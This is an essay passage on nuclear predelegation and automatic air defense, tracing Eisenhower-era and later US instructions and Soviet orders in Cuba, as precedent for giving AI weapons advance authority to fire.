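# Authority to fire given in advance: nuclear predelegation, automatic air defense and the precedent for machine-speed war

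## What does it mean to give authority to fire in advance, and why do militaries do it?

Predelegation is permission to use force that a leader or senior commander gives in advance, so that subordinates can act under stated conditions without a further order. The practice long predates nuclear weapons. Before radio, governments gave naval captains written orders for situations they might meet out of reach of home. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter on nuclear and cyber command, suppose that Stone Age chieftains did something similar with their warriors. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let American officers use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Air-defense crews today work under standing rules about what they may shoot at, and many warships carry guns that fire by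 themselves once the crew switches on the right mode.

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in these arrangements. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a September hearing in Washington where critics raised that concern. The extreme case is machine-speed war, in which the decisions that matter come faster than people can review them one by one. People who want to give AI weapons advance permission to fire can cite decades of precedent, but the strength of that precedent depends on what authority earlier militaries handed over and why.

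### A commander, a unit, a machine setting

Militaries can give advance authority to fire to a commander or a whole class of units, or build it into a machine's settings. These arrangements differ mainly in who decides whether to fire in a particular case, and when they decide.

A commander, meaning whoever holds the post at the time, receives written instructions that set out the conditions for firing. That person must later decide whether the situation meets those conditions and give an order. The instructions may leave much room for interpretation, because their drafters could only guess at the circumstances.

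A standing rule covers every crew of a given kind. For example, an air-defense unit's weapons control status sets whether the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly or only at what it has identified as hostile. The people applying the rule may be quite junior, and their judgment is narrower than a general's because they mostly decide what an object on the radar screen is.

With a machine setting, people choose criteria such as speed, height and heading beforehand, and the system then fires at whatever meets them. People authorized the setting and switched it on, so no legal right has passed to the computer. But no one has to judge the particular target when the system fires. People decided what it should fire at hours or years earlier, without having seen that aircraft or missile.

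In practice, militaries combine these forms. A destroyer captain who has authority to fire under rules set by superiors may use it to put the ship's weapons in an automatic mode. After an accident, it can then be hard to tell which layer of permission was at fault.

A fair amount of shooting without orders needs no predelegation, because US commanders always keep the right to defend their own unit. *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a US Air Force doctrine paper, notes that this right may or may not extend to defending others, normally depending on special instructions.

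### Who may decide what

Engagement authority is the right to decide that a unit may fire on a particular target. In American air defense, it starts with the joint force commander, who usually delegates it to an area air defense commander, who may delegate it to regions or sectors. The authority to identify a radar contact and the authority to ready a weapon against it are both separate from engagement authority, so a battery can have orders to track an aircraft without having permission to fire on it.

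Launch authority is the right to order the release of a missile or nuclear weapon, usually for attack or retaliation. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the American solution to the problem of civilian control. Predelegation formally complies with this rule. Feaver and Geers explain that the advance instructions take the place of the order the president would have given, which makes the commander's action legal.

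Both kinds of authority depend on identifying targets correctly. IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply with a code. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, because it may have a broken transponder or outdated codes, or may be an airliner that carries no military codes. Some systems, including Aegis and Patriot, can also assign identities automatically, which saves time in a crowded sky but raises the risk of mistaking friendly or civilian aircraft for attackers.

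### Approving a shot and stopping one

In a semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot and fires only if a person approves. In an automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. The results may be much the same when the operator is alert and well informed. But if the operator does nothing, whether from confusion, distraction or injury, only the system in automatic mode fires. Being able to stop the system also helps only if there is enough time to notice a mistake. An operator who needs ten seconds to see that a track is a friendly jet cannot prevent a launch that happens after five.

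The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes systems that an operator can override, so a ship's gun in automatic mode counts as autonomous even with a sailor watching it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the American categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on technical sophistication. A decades-old gun can therefore count as autonomous, while an elaborate AI targeting program that waits for an operator's click does not. Specialists describe the supervising person as "on the loop", and a human as "out of the loop" when the system needs no further intervention. Just Security's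 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) criticizes the routine conflation of these terms.

### Too little time

One reason to give permission early is that an attack may be over before anyone can ask for it. A sea-skimming missile, which flies a few meters above the waves, shows how little time there can be. A ship's radar cannot see it until it comes over the horizon, at a distance of roughly

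d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in meters. For an antenna at 16 m and a missile at 4 m the roots are 4 and 2, so the distance is 4.12 × 6, or about 25 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 82 seconds. At 900 m/s it needs 27.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to detect the missile and form a steady track, and identification takes another 10. The crew also wants to hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to get that far. These figures are invented for illustration, but they are not absurd.

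| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 82 | 27 |
| Last 3 km, too close to wait for | −10 | −3 |
| Detection and tracking | −10 | −10 |
| Identification | −10 | −10 |
| Interceptor flight | −5 | −5 |
| Left for a decision | 47 | −1 |

A captain has 45 seconds against the slower missile, enough to ask the crew a question or two and perhaps to fire again after a miss. With the faster missile, time runs out before the captain can start to decide. If better equipment halved the times for detection and identification, the captain would have 9 seconds.

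A taller mast adds little warning time, because height enters the formula as a square root. Raising the antenna from 16 m to 25 m adds about 4 km, which is under 5 seconds at the higher speed. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle see the same missile some 234 km away, more than four minutes out, if it can distinguish so small an object from the sea clutter. The shortage of time is therefore partly a shortage of sensors, and a navy can sometimes add sensors instead of giving authority to fire in advance. The constant 4.12 assumes ordinary bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, and moist air just above the water can make the real detection range longer or shorter.

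Recent combat also suggests that commanders get only a small part of the warning time to decide. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a CBS broadcast from early 2024 in which Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said he could see Houthi missiles one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do. These were ballistic missiles flying at about 3,000 miles an hour, and the formula does not apply to them because they arrive from high above the horizon. No admiral ashore could have made the decision in that time, so the authority to engage had to be on the ship already. This does not show that a machine had to have it, since Smith described the decision as his own. There was even less time for a human to decide in another incident from the same broadcast, when a destroyer used its last-resort gun against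 a cruise missile about a mile away. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that distance in a little over 5 seconds.

The U.S. Air Force paper warns that coordination among local, state and federal agencies could also slow the defense of bases inside the United States against drones unless commanders account for it in advance. In general, it advises delegating air-defense authorities to the lowest practical level.

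### Nobody left to ask

The other reason is that superiors may be dead or out of reach. An attacker who kills the president, or cuts communications with the forces, could leave a nuclear arsenal intact but unusable. Feaver and Geers consider presidential succession a poor remedy. The line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, many of whom might die in the same attack, and few of whom would know the war plans. Passing command down the military ranks instead is legally doubtful, and several people could each believe they are in charge if contact with one of them is repeatedly lost and restored. Predelegation keeps legal authority with the elected leader and costs almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive any attack.

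Feaver and Geers say specialization also pushes militaries to give authority in advance, because few people have the training to fight a nuclear or cyber war competently. This seems a weak reason at best, since it explains why experts should carry out a decision but not why they should have the right to make it.

The two main reasons for giving authority in advance call for different safeguards. When time is short, the superior is alive and in touch but cannot answer quickly enough. The superior can still narrow the list of targets, limit the area and set an expiry beforehand, and can order crews back to an approval mode once the threat has passed. The weak point is identifying the target in the last seconds, so protection has to come from sensors, IFF and a stop control that someone has time to use.

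Once contact is lost, the commander may have hours to think, but the superior can no longer narrow or cancel the authority. A permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from elsewhere, would defeat the purpose of predelegation if only the unreachable superiors held the code. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this authority must have everything needed for a valid order, and could therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below. The remaining safeguards are choosing trustworthy officers, setting strict written conditions, and requiring that authority return to the leader when communications are restored. Feaver and Geers doubt that the return would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis.

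Permission to fire when contact is lost is also risky because contact can be lost for innocent reasons. Cyber attacks make this problem worse. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of a wargame with 580 players, found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but did encourage predelegation or automation. A government that distrusts its own communications therefore has more reason to delegate authority to fire, even though lost contact is then weaker evidence that its leadership has been destroyed.

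Some analysts would rather remove the time pressure. An article in War on the Rocks describes the present American approach, in which the president may have to decide on retaliation before anyone has established that a warning is genuine, and proposes deciding only once an attack is under way. This would ease the time problem but worsen the problem of lost contact, because retaliation would depend more on leaders and communications surviving the first strikes.

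### Always, never, and under civilian control

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. As another War on the Rocks article puts it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without such an order. Measures that serve one of these goals tend to hurt the other. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose code never arrives.

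Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control well beyond what governments expect for ordinary weapons. A launch can satisfy "never" and still violate this demand. For example, a general might fire under valid instructions, in circumstances those instructions cover, when the president would have preferred to wait. The weapons would have worked and the order would have been lawful, but the war would not have been fought as the president wanted. Such disagreements are easy to foresee, because officers may feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, while civilians may accept the loss of some forces to keep a conflict from growing.

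The chapter argues that predelegation appears to strengthen civilian control, because the president can make the terms as tight as he likes. It also argues that predelegation favors "always" at the expense of both other demands. These claims are in tension, but I think both can be true.

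## How did US presidents hand down authority to use nuclear weapons, and what limited it?

President Eisenhower wanted commanders to be able to answer an attack with nuclear weapons without his order, but to wait for his order otherwise. Between 1956 and 1960 he approved a series of documents meant to ensure both. He started with air defense, where giving up control seemed least dangerous.

### Nuclear rockets against bombers

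American air defenders in the mid-1950s had trouble hitting fast, high-flying bombers, but a small nuclear warhead could miss by a wide margin and still destroy both the aircraft and the bomb it carried. In February 1955 a scientific panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, urged Eisenhower to make such warheads the main air-defense weapon and to let the military use them instantly. The panel expected little harm to people on the ground, since all the air-defense weapons together would have roughly the explosive power of one strategic bomb. This account comes from *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

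*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) quotes Eisenhower asking the National Security Council in February 1956 whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. That April, Eisenhower authorized air-defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Detailed procedures followed in December.

This authority soon became public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* that his forces could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft without asking anyone. The Pentagon had cleared the article, and few people reacted until the *New York Times* picked up the story a year later.

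By 1961 air-defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, which made the advance authority to use them hard to narrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, General John Gerhart of the North American air-defense command asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that authority still applied around Florida, where local rules allowed only conventional explosives. The Chiefs told him to use only conventional weapons there unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. This was possible in Florida because the missile battalion on its way to Miami had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles. Elsewhere, according to the National Security Archive, batteries with the same type of missile had two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites, so a nationwide order to hold nuclear fire would have left them nearly disarmed.

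### A wider permission

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a staff analysis written the following year by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, describes its terms. The authorization kept the air-defense authority and added defense against attack from the sea, defense of American forces abroad or in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. None of this could take effect until the Pentagon had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved the result.

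That took more than two years, partly because American commanders would be using nuclear weapons from allied countries, and perhaps over them. Eisenhower decided in June 1958 that commanders must not violate agreements with those countries. He also had the State Department look for agreements that hindered American forces from defending themselves, with a view to changing them. Lay noticed that the next draft loosened one clause. The earlier text required a host country's consent, but the new one required a commander only to respect applicable agreements, "if any".

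In late 1959 Eisenhower approved orders from the Joint Chiefs to the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998). Work on the master text continued until May 1960. Censors removed many passages from the released copies, so some limits appear only in drafts and later summaries.

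### What a commander had to establish

A commander first had to judge that there was no time to ask for permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed nuclear use when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. "Clearly" sets a fairly high bar, but the commander decided whether it had been met. Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) quotes a February 1957 draft that openly left the matter to the commander's judgment. The draft also distinguished a commander who could not get a decision from one who had no time to seek it, so the second could in principle act even if communications were working.

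Next, the attack had to be of the right kind. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the main cases:

- a submarine firing missiles at the United States
- missile, bomber or other air attacks on a "major U.S. force"
- a major assault by Soviet or Chinese bloc forces on an area abroad that major American forces occupied
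- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

The word "major" was meant to keep a border skirmish or a clash between patrols from starting a nuclear war. The 1957 draft excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor forces. Under the later instructions, according to the National Security Archive (2001), the attackers also had to show an "evident intention" of making the American force militarily ineffective. A commander therefore had to judge the importance of the force under attack, the scale of the assault and the enemy's purpose. The enemy's purpose is very hard to judge in the opening minutes of a battle, when a limited attack and the first wave of a large one may look alike.

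Lay found other weaknesses in the August 1958 draft. It defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, yet gave as an example a single submarine trying to enter a large American port underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft belonged to the Soviet or Chinese bloc. Lay asked whether a war in the Middle East might bring attacks from outside the bloc. This mattered because the answer could determine which country American nuclear weapons struck.

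The advance authority also covered conventional attacks on American forces overseas. Apart from the mention of missiles, Burr found no distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on those forces. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had thus given general advance permission to use nuclear weapons first. He had reservations about this, but NATO planned at the time to use them early in any big war in Central Europe.

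### What the commander could strike, and for how long

The February 1957 draft allowed a commander to use only as many weapons as necessary, no larger than necessary, and only against necessary military targets. It also required an immediate report to the president after any use. But "necessary" was open to interpretation, and the reporting rule could not prevent a first strike, though it might let the president stop a second one.

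The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) gives the clearest picture of the target limits. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote it for President Lyndon Johnson, who by then had approved updated instructions that he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Situation | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
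| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the US | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

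Commanders had the most freedom to use nuclear weapons where the explosions would be over the ocean or high in the air. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons mattered much less if they hit only military forces. Feaver and Geers accept a version of this argument. They say that defensive weapons work only if fired within a very short time, and that an unauthorized defensive shot puts less pressure on the enemy to escalate. However, a Soviet leader who heard of nuclear explosions might not have made the same distinction.

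The loophole in the last row of the table let a general stop trying to reach Washington if further attempts would mean losing his forces, which is also when he would most want to use nuclear weapons. The ban on striking the Soviet Union was meant to keep such a battle from becoming a general war. It seems to have been an improvement on the 1958 draft, which let a commander hit all elements of the attacking force, including those inside Soviet bloc territory. Lay had warned that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation.

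The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or whoever was acting in the president's place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. Nobody could recall a ballistic missile, so this protection covered less of the arsenal as missiles replaced bombers.

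The Atlantic order also guarded against mistaking a communications failure for an attack. The commander had to identify every means of communication in advance and use all of them to find out whether an attack had taken place. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. Silence on every channel is far stronger evidence than one failed radio circuit, but it is still indirect. Eisenhower had wanted it to be "very clear" that the commander knew in fact of a nuclear attack on the continental United States, but under the passages now public, the Atlantic commander could infer an attack from the loss of communication.

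### How well Eisenhower's safeguards worked

Eisenhower did much of the tightening himself. He checked the drafts for loose wording, wrote some passages, and told Deputy Defense Secretary Thomas Gates in November 1959 that he also wanted to approve any supplementary guidance. He worried about "giving license" to the Pentagon and its commanders. His work on the drafts improved the text and helped him understand what it permitted. His successors inherited the instructions without having done that work.

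Eisenhower also let very few people read the instructions. According to Burr, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned at a White House meeting in June 1958 that they would leak to allies, who might restrict American nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify he had shown them to no one else. The secrecy held for more than twenty years. It limited how many people could invoke the authority, but it also left hardly anyone able to check its use. A bomber crew that had never seen the conditions could not tell whether a general's order met them. Even the officials who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications could not freely discuss predelegation, though it was the government's main remedy for those weaknesses.

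Secrecy also protected presidents from having to defend the policy. In the 1964 campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, said commanders already had some nuclear authority, and Johnson denied it. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

Eisenhower asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they would be of "one mind" on the letter and spirit of the instructions. This was sensible because so much depended on words like "major" and "clearly". But a briefing can only establish that officers understand a text in an office in peacetime, and it has to be repeated for each new commander.

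Preventing commanders from passing the authority further down the chain, known as sub-delegation, proved harder. At a meeting in December 1958, Eisenhower insisted that commanders get specific presidential approval before passing it to lower levels, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. But his own 1957 authorization had extended, where necessary, to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, which would have included the Seventh Army. The operational reason for going that low was that an attack that could kill the president could also kill the general who held his authority. By November 1968, according to Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, the instructions to four major commands included arrangements for passing on "personal authority" if the commander was unavailable.

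### Two commanders who worried people

The best-known report of sub-delegation comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, who headed American forces in the Pacific from 1958 to 1964, had passed nuclear authority to subordinates because communications across the Pacific often failed.

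Ellsberg's account is best treated as credible testimony from one informed witness. He was well placed to learn this, but he published the memoir more than half a century after the events and had lost the nuclear documents he once copied. A National Security Archive list of sixteen declassified papers on predelegation from 1956 to 1964 includes no order by Felt. The story is still plausible, because Eisenhower worried that commanders would pass the authority on, and Pacific Command was among the four commands that later had formal arrangements for doing so. If Felt's subordinates commanded numbered fleets, he might even have argued that the 1957 authorization covered them, though not that he had the specific approval Eisenhower demanded.

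A remark by General Curtis LeMay raised a different worry. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them "before they take off the ground". Feaver and Geers quote the remark from Fred Kaplan's 1983 book *The Wizards of Armageddon*. The instructions as later approved did not allow this. They let commanders act against an imminent missile attack from the sea, but only with strikes in the air or at sea, and they allowed a strategic attack on the Soviet Union only after a nuclear attack had taken place.

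LeMay made the remark before the implementing instructions existed, so he was not defying them, and he may have been boasting, but the remark is still hard to dismiss. According to Feaver and Geers, he had argued since 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had that authority in practice. A definition of "attack" would give little guidance to a general who thought a first strike was the only way to save his bombers. Eisenhower relied instead on trust in his top commanders, which Burr judges was great. Because these men controlled the weapons, no wording could have replaced that trust.

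### Furtherance

Before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, General Andrew Goodpaster, an Eisenhower aide, showed him a booklet on the predelegation instructions (Burr, 2025). Ten days into the new administration, Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander facing a large Soviet action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions unchanged, and they stayed in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

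Defense Secretary Robert McNamara turned against predelegation too, at least for a while. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, code-named Furtherance. His reason does not appear in the released papers, but perhaps he had no better way to prepare for the loss of the president.

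According to the National Security Archive (2018), Goodpaster clarified in March 1964 that "Sino-Soviet" in the predelegation instructions meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, excluding only Yugoslavia. If the Soviet Union attacked alone and nobody could reach the president or a successor, American commanders could therefore retaliate against China, Poland and Albania as well. Since late 1962 the regular nuclear war plan had offered the president five attack options and the ability to spare particular countries, so a general acting in the president's absence had a cruder plan. Bundy's summary for Johnson that September described the retaliation only as an attack on the Soviet Union.

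On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings about Vietnam, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed three changes. The *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) cover the discussion in a single page:

- Under the old orders, an attack on the United States called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Under the new ones, commanders could respond against one of the two, and in a limited way, since the attack might be small or accidental.
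- A conventional attack would bring a conventional response, where the existing plan had called for a nuclear one.
- Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. The second summarized nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said the old arrangement "was dangerous." All the military chiefs who spoke agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

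Clifford's account of the old orders is hard to reconcile with Bundy's. According to Bundy's summary, the orders allowed nuclear strikes only on the attacking forces in response to a conventional assault overseas. Clifford spoke of a full response against two countries and of a nuclear response to conventional attack, without separating the cases. Burr cannot tell which "plan" Clifford meant for the conventional case, and the notes may compress a longer briefing. Eisenhower's instructions read as permission to retaliate, but Clifford said the former orders had "ordered" the response. If he was speaking precisely, commanders had less freedom to hold back than the word "predelegation" suggests.

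By the time of that meeting, the Soviet Union had built forces that could survive an American strike and hit back, so a reflexive attack on the wrong country would have been suicidal. But China had been acting independently of Moscow for years, and the regular war plan already took account of that. Furtherance lagged well behind that plan, probably partly because so few people knew it existed.

### Is there still any predelegation?

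Whether any American commander has advance nuclear authority today is not public.

What happened after 1968 is also unclear. Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance papers to Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, but the available record does not show whether Nixon changed the policy. Feaver and Geers, citing Feaver's own 1992 book, *Guarding the Guardians*, write that in 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some, if not all, of the 1950s provisions. This does not establish that any were revoked. The analyst Bruce Blair concluded that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s.

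Knight-Boyle goes further and writes that the government eventually eliminated predelegation entirely. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais, she says the last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992. It had let the head of the North American air-defense command use low-yield nuclear weapons under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. This may well be right, but the date is odd because the Archive says the last nuclear air-defense weapons were retired in 1986. The authority seems to have lasted about six years longer than the weapons it was written for.

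Official statements do not establish whether predelegation survived. In 2024 the Pentagon reaffirmed that the president is the sole authority for nuclear use, but Eisenhower could have said the same in 1960, because his commanders would have been acting on his authorization. When a government panel released the instructions in 2001, it withheld some passages, apparently because the Pentagon objected that they related to war plans still in effect. That suggests some continuity in planning, but it is weak evidence that predelegation continued.

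### Locks and lost contact

Eisenhower's instructions relied on officers obeying them. From the 1960s on, coded locks called permissive action links spread through the arsenal and added a physical barrier.

A commander who has lost contact with Washington must already have the code to use a locked weapon. The lock then restrains a pilot or a missile crew, but not the commander. If an attack might destroy the commander's headquarters, a deputy or an airborne command post must have the code too, and the lock doesn't restrain anyone who has it. This makes it hard for a lock to enforce a ban on sub-delegation while also allowing for the commander's death.

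Submarines were the hardest case because they hide by staying quiet and may be out of contact for long periods. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to submarine missiles only in 1997. Until then, a crew that had lost contact was still physically able to launch, whether or not it had permission. A president's control depends on both authority and physical ability, since a government can abolish predelegation on paper but leave crews able to launch, or keep predelegation but make it unusable by withholding codes.

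### Why not let a successor decide?

Feaver and Geers prefer predelegation both to presidential succession and to devolution, the handing of command down the military ranks, partly because they doubt that successors would be prepared. The historical record supports that doubt. Since the late 1950s a military aide has followed the president with the "football", a briefcase of emergency documents that from the Kennedy years included war plans. Lyndon Johnson sent his back when he was vice president, and Burr finds no sign that any of the next four vice presidents had one. Jimmy Carter assigned one to Walter Mondale in the late 1970s, after some sixteen years in which the vice president probably had none.

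Top officials were unsure who would have authority if the president was killed or out of reach. At a meeting in March 1964, when there was no vice president, a military aide noted that if nobody could reach the president, "the power is in McNamara's hands", meaning the secretary of defense. But by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. If an attack had killed Johnson, the Speaker and the secretary might each have begun giving orders. Eisenhower's instructions partly solved this problem by authorizing the secretary of defense, as well as the commanders, to order retaliation, so the secretary could act on the dead president's permission without claiming to be president.

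Succession could also be too slow in an attack. A 1978 Defense Science Board study, which Feaver and Geers quote, considered an attack that caught the president in Washington. The president could either command the forces until the warheads arrived or try to escape. With predelegation in place, a president could leave without first deciding whether to retaliate.

However, a successor could do things that a predelegated commander could not. Advance instructions can authorize a strike, but they are a poor basis for accepting a ceasefire or deciding that retaliation would no longer serve any purpose. War planners made it possible to spare Moscow and Beijing so that a president would have someone left to negotiate with, but a commander carrying out the 1964 version of Furtherance apparently had no such choice. Predelegation therefore works best as a stopgap until a lawful successor is found,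 which is how Eisenhower framed it, though by then there may be nothing left for the successor to decide.

### Why civilians accepted the risk

Peter Roman, a political scientist who studied Eisenhower's decisions, asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up some control over nuclear weapons and accepted the added danger. Eisenhower's reasoning explains much of this. He thought Soviet leaders would not make decisions that destroyed their own country, so he considered the conditions for nuclear use unlikely to arise. He also trusted a handful of generals, many of whom he had probably known for years. Warning and communications were so poor in the 1950s that refusing to delegate might have left the United States without an assured response.

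These reasons explain Kennedy's and Johnson's decisions less well. Both kept the instructions despite warnings from their own advisers. Cancelling them would have meant telling the military that a strike on Washington might go unanswered, while leaving them in place required no action. General Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually came to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning systems and communications contributed to this change by reducing the benefits.

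For decades, up to seven senior American officers at a time held predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, and no commander ever used one under that authority, even during several severe crises. This record is reassuring about one danger, that an officer would abuse the authority, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of a disastrous misuse were 10 percent each year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through 30 years safely would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Thirty years without misuse therefore make a yearly risk above 10 percent unlikely, but they don't rule out a risk of 2 percent, which would produce the same record more than half the time.

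The record contains no evidence about the other danger. The Soviet Union never launched a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces in Europe, so no commander ever had to decide whether an attack was "major", whether silence from Washington meant that the president was dead, or whether to return control to Washington once communications were restored. The absence of a Soviet attack does not show that predelegation deterred one, because the instructions were secret and the Soviet Union had many other reasons to avoid a nuclear war.

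## How have other states handed down launch authority, and what happened when it was tested?

In October 1962, Soviet officers in and around Cuba came much closer than any American commander to deciding for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. Iranian missile and drone units kept firing in 2026 after an air strike killed the country's supreme leader. The Soviet Union and North Korea planned to launch nuclear strikes if their leadership was attacked, but no war has tested those plans.

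### What General Pliyev could do in Cuba

Along with the long-range missiles that set off the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union secretly sent Cuba 98 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of about 180 km, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for Il-28 aircraft. The Archive's editors believe that officers under General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the whole force, needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles but not the tactical weapons. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, found no technical safeguards on any of the nuclear weapons in Cuba. On either account, Moscow had only its orders to stop officers in Cuba from firing the tactical weapons.

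The defense ministry drew up two sets of orders for Pliyev dated 8 September 1962, but the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov, signed only one. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), the signed directive, left it to the Soviet government to decide whether the troops would fight. The long-range missiles were to fire on a signal from Moscow, and the cruise missile regiment facing the American base at Guantánamo needed a signal from the General Staff. Pliyev could decide when to use the air-defense forces.

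The unsigned order, drafted in the names of Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), would have let Pliyev use the tactical nuclear weapons on his own decision. It set these conditions:

- enemy troops had landed on Cuba, and ships carrying more of them were gathering in its territorial waters
- the fight to destroy them was dragging on
- Pliyev could not get instructions from the defense minister

Under the draft, Pliyev could strike only enemy forces on land and near the coast. It allowed him to make the decision "personally", which seems to bar him from delegating it further. The draft broadly resembles Eisenhower's instructions, which also required lost contact and limited the targets. Kramer says the draft required every other means of defense to have proved insufficient, but the Russian text is looser. Almost any contested landing takes longer to defeat than the defenders would like, so Pliyev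 could have met the Russian text's condition early in the battle.

Malinovsky never signed the draft. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, presented it at a conference in Havana in 1992 and said Malinovsky had given commanders the same authority orally before they left for Cuba. Many other Soviet veterans later said the same. The Archive's editors suspect that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not approved the draft. Kramer concludes that Pliyev had no authority to order nuclear use at any time during the crisis. Gribkov and Kramer could both be right if Malinovsky gave oral permission in the summer and Moscow withdrew it when the crisis began.

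The records from October fit that reading fairly well. On the evening of 22 October, with President Kennedy about to speak on television, the Soviet leadership considered how to respond to an invasion. The notes in *Presidium Protocol 60* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962) include the idea of using tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault while holding back the strategic ones. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning to avoid giving the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons themselves.

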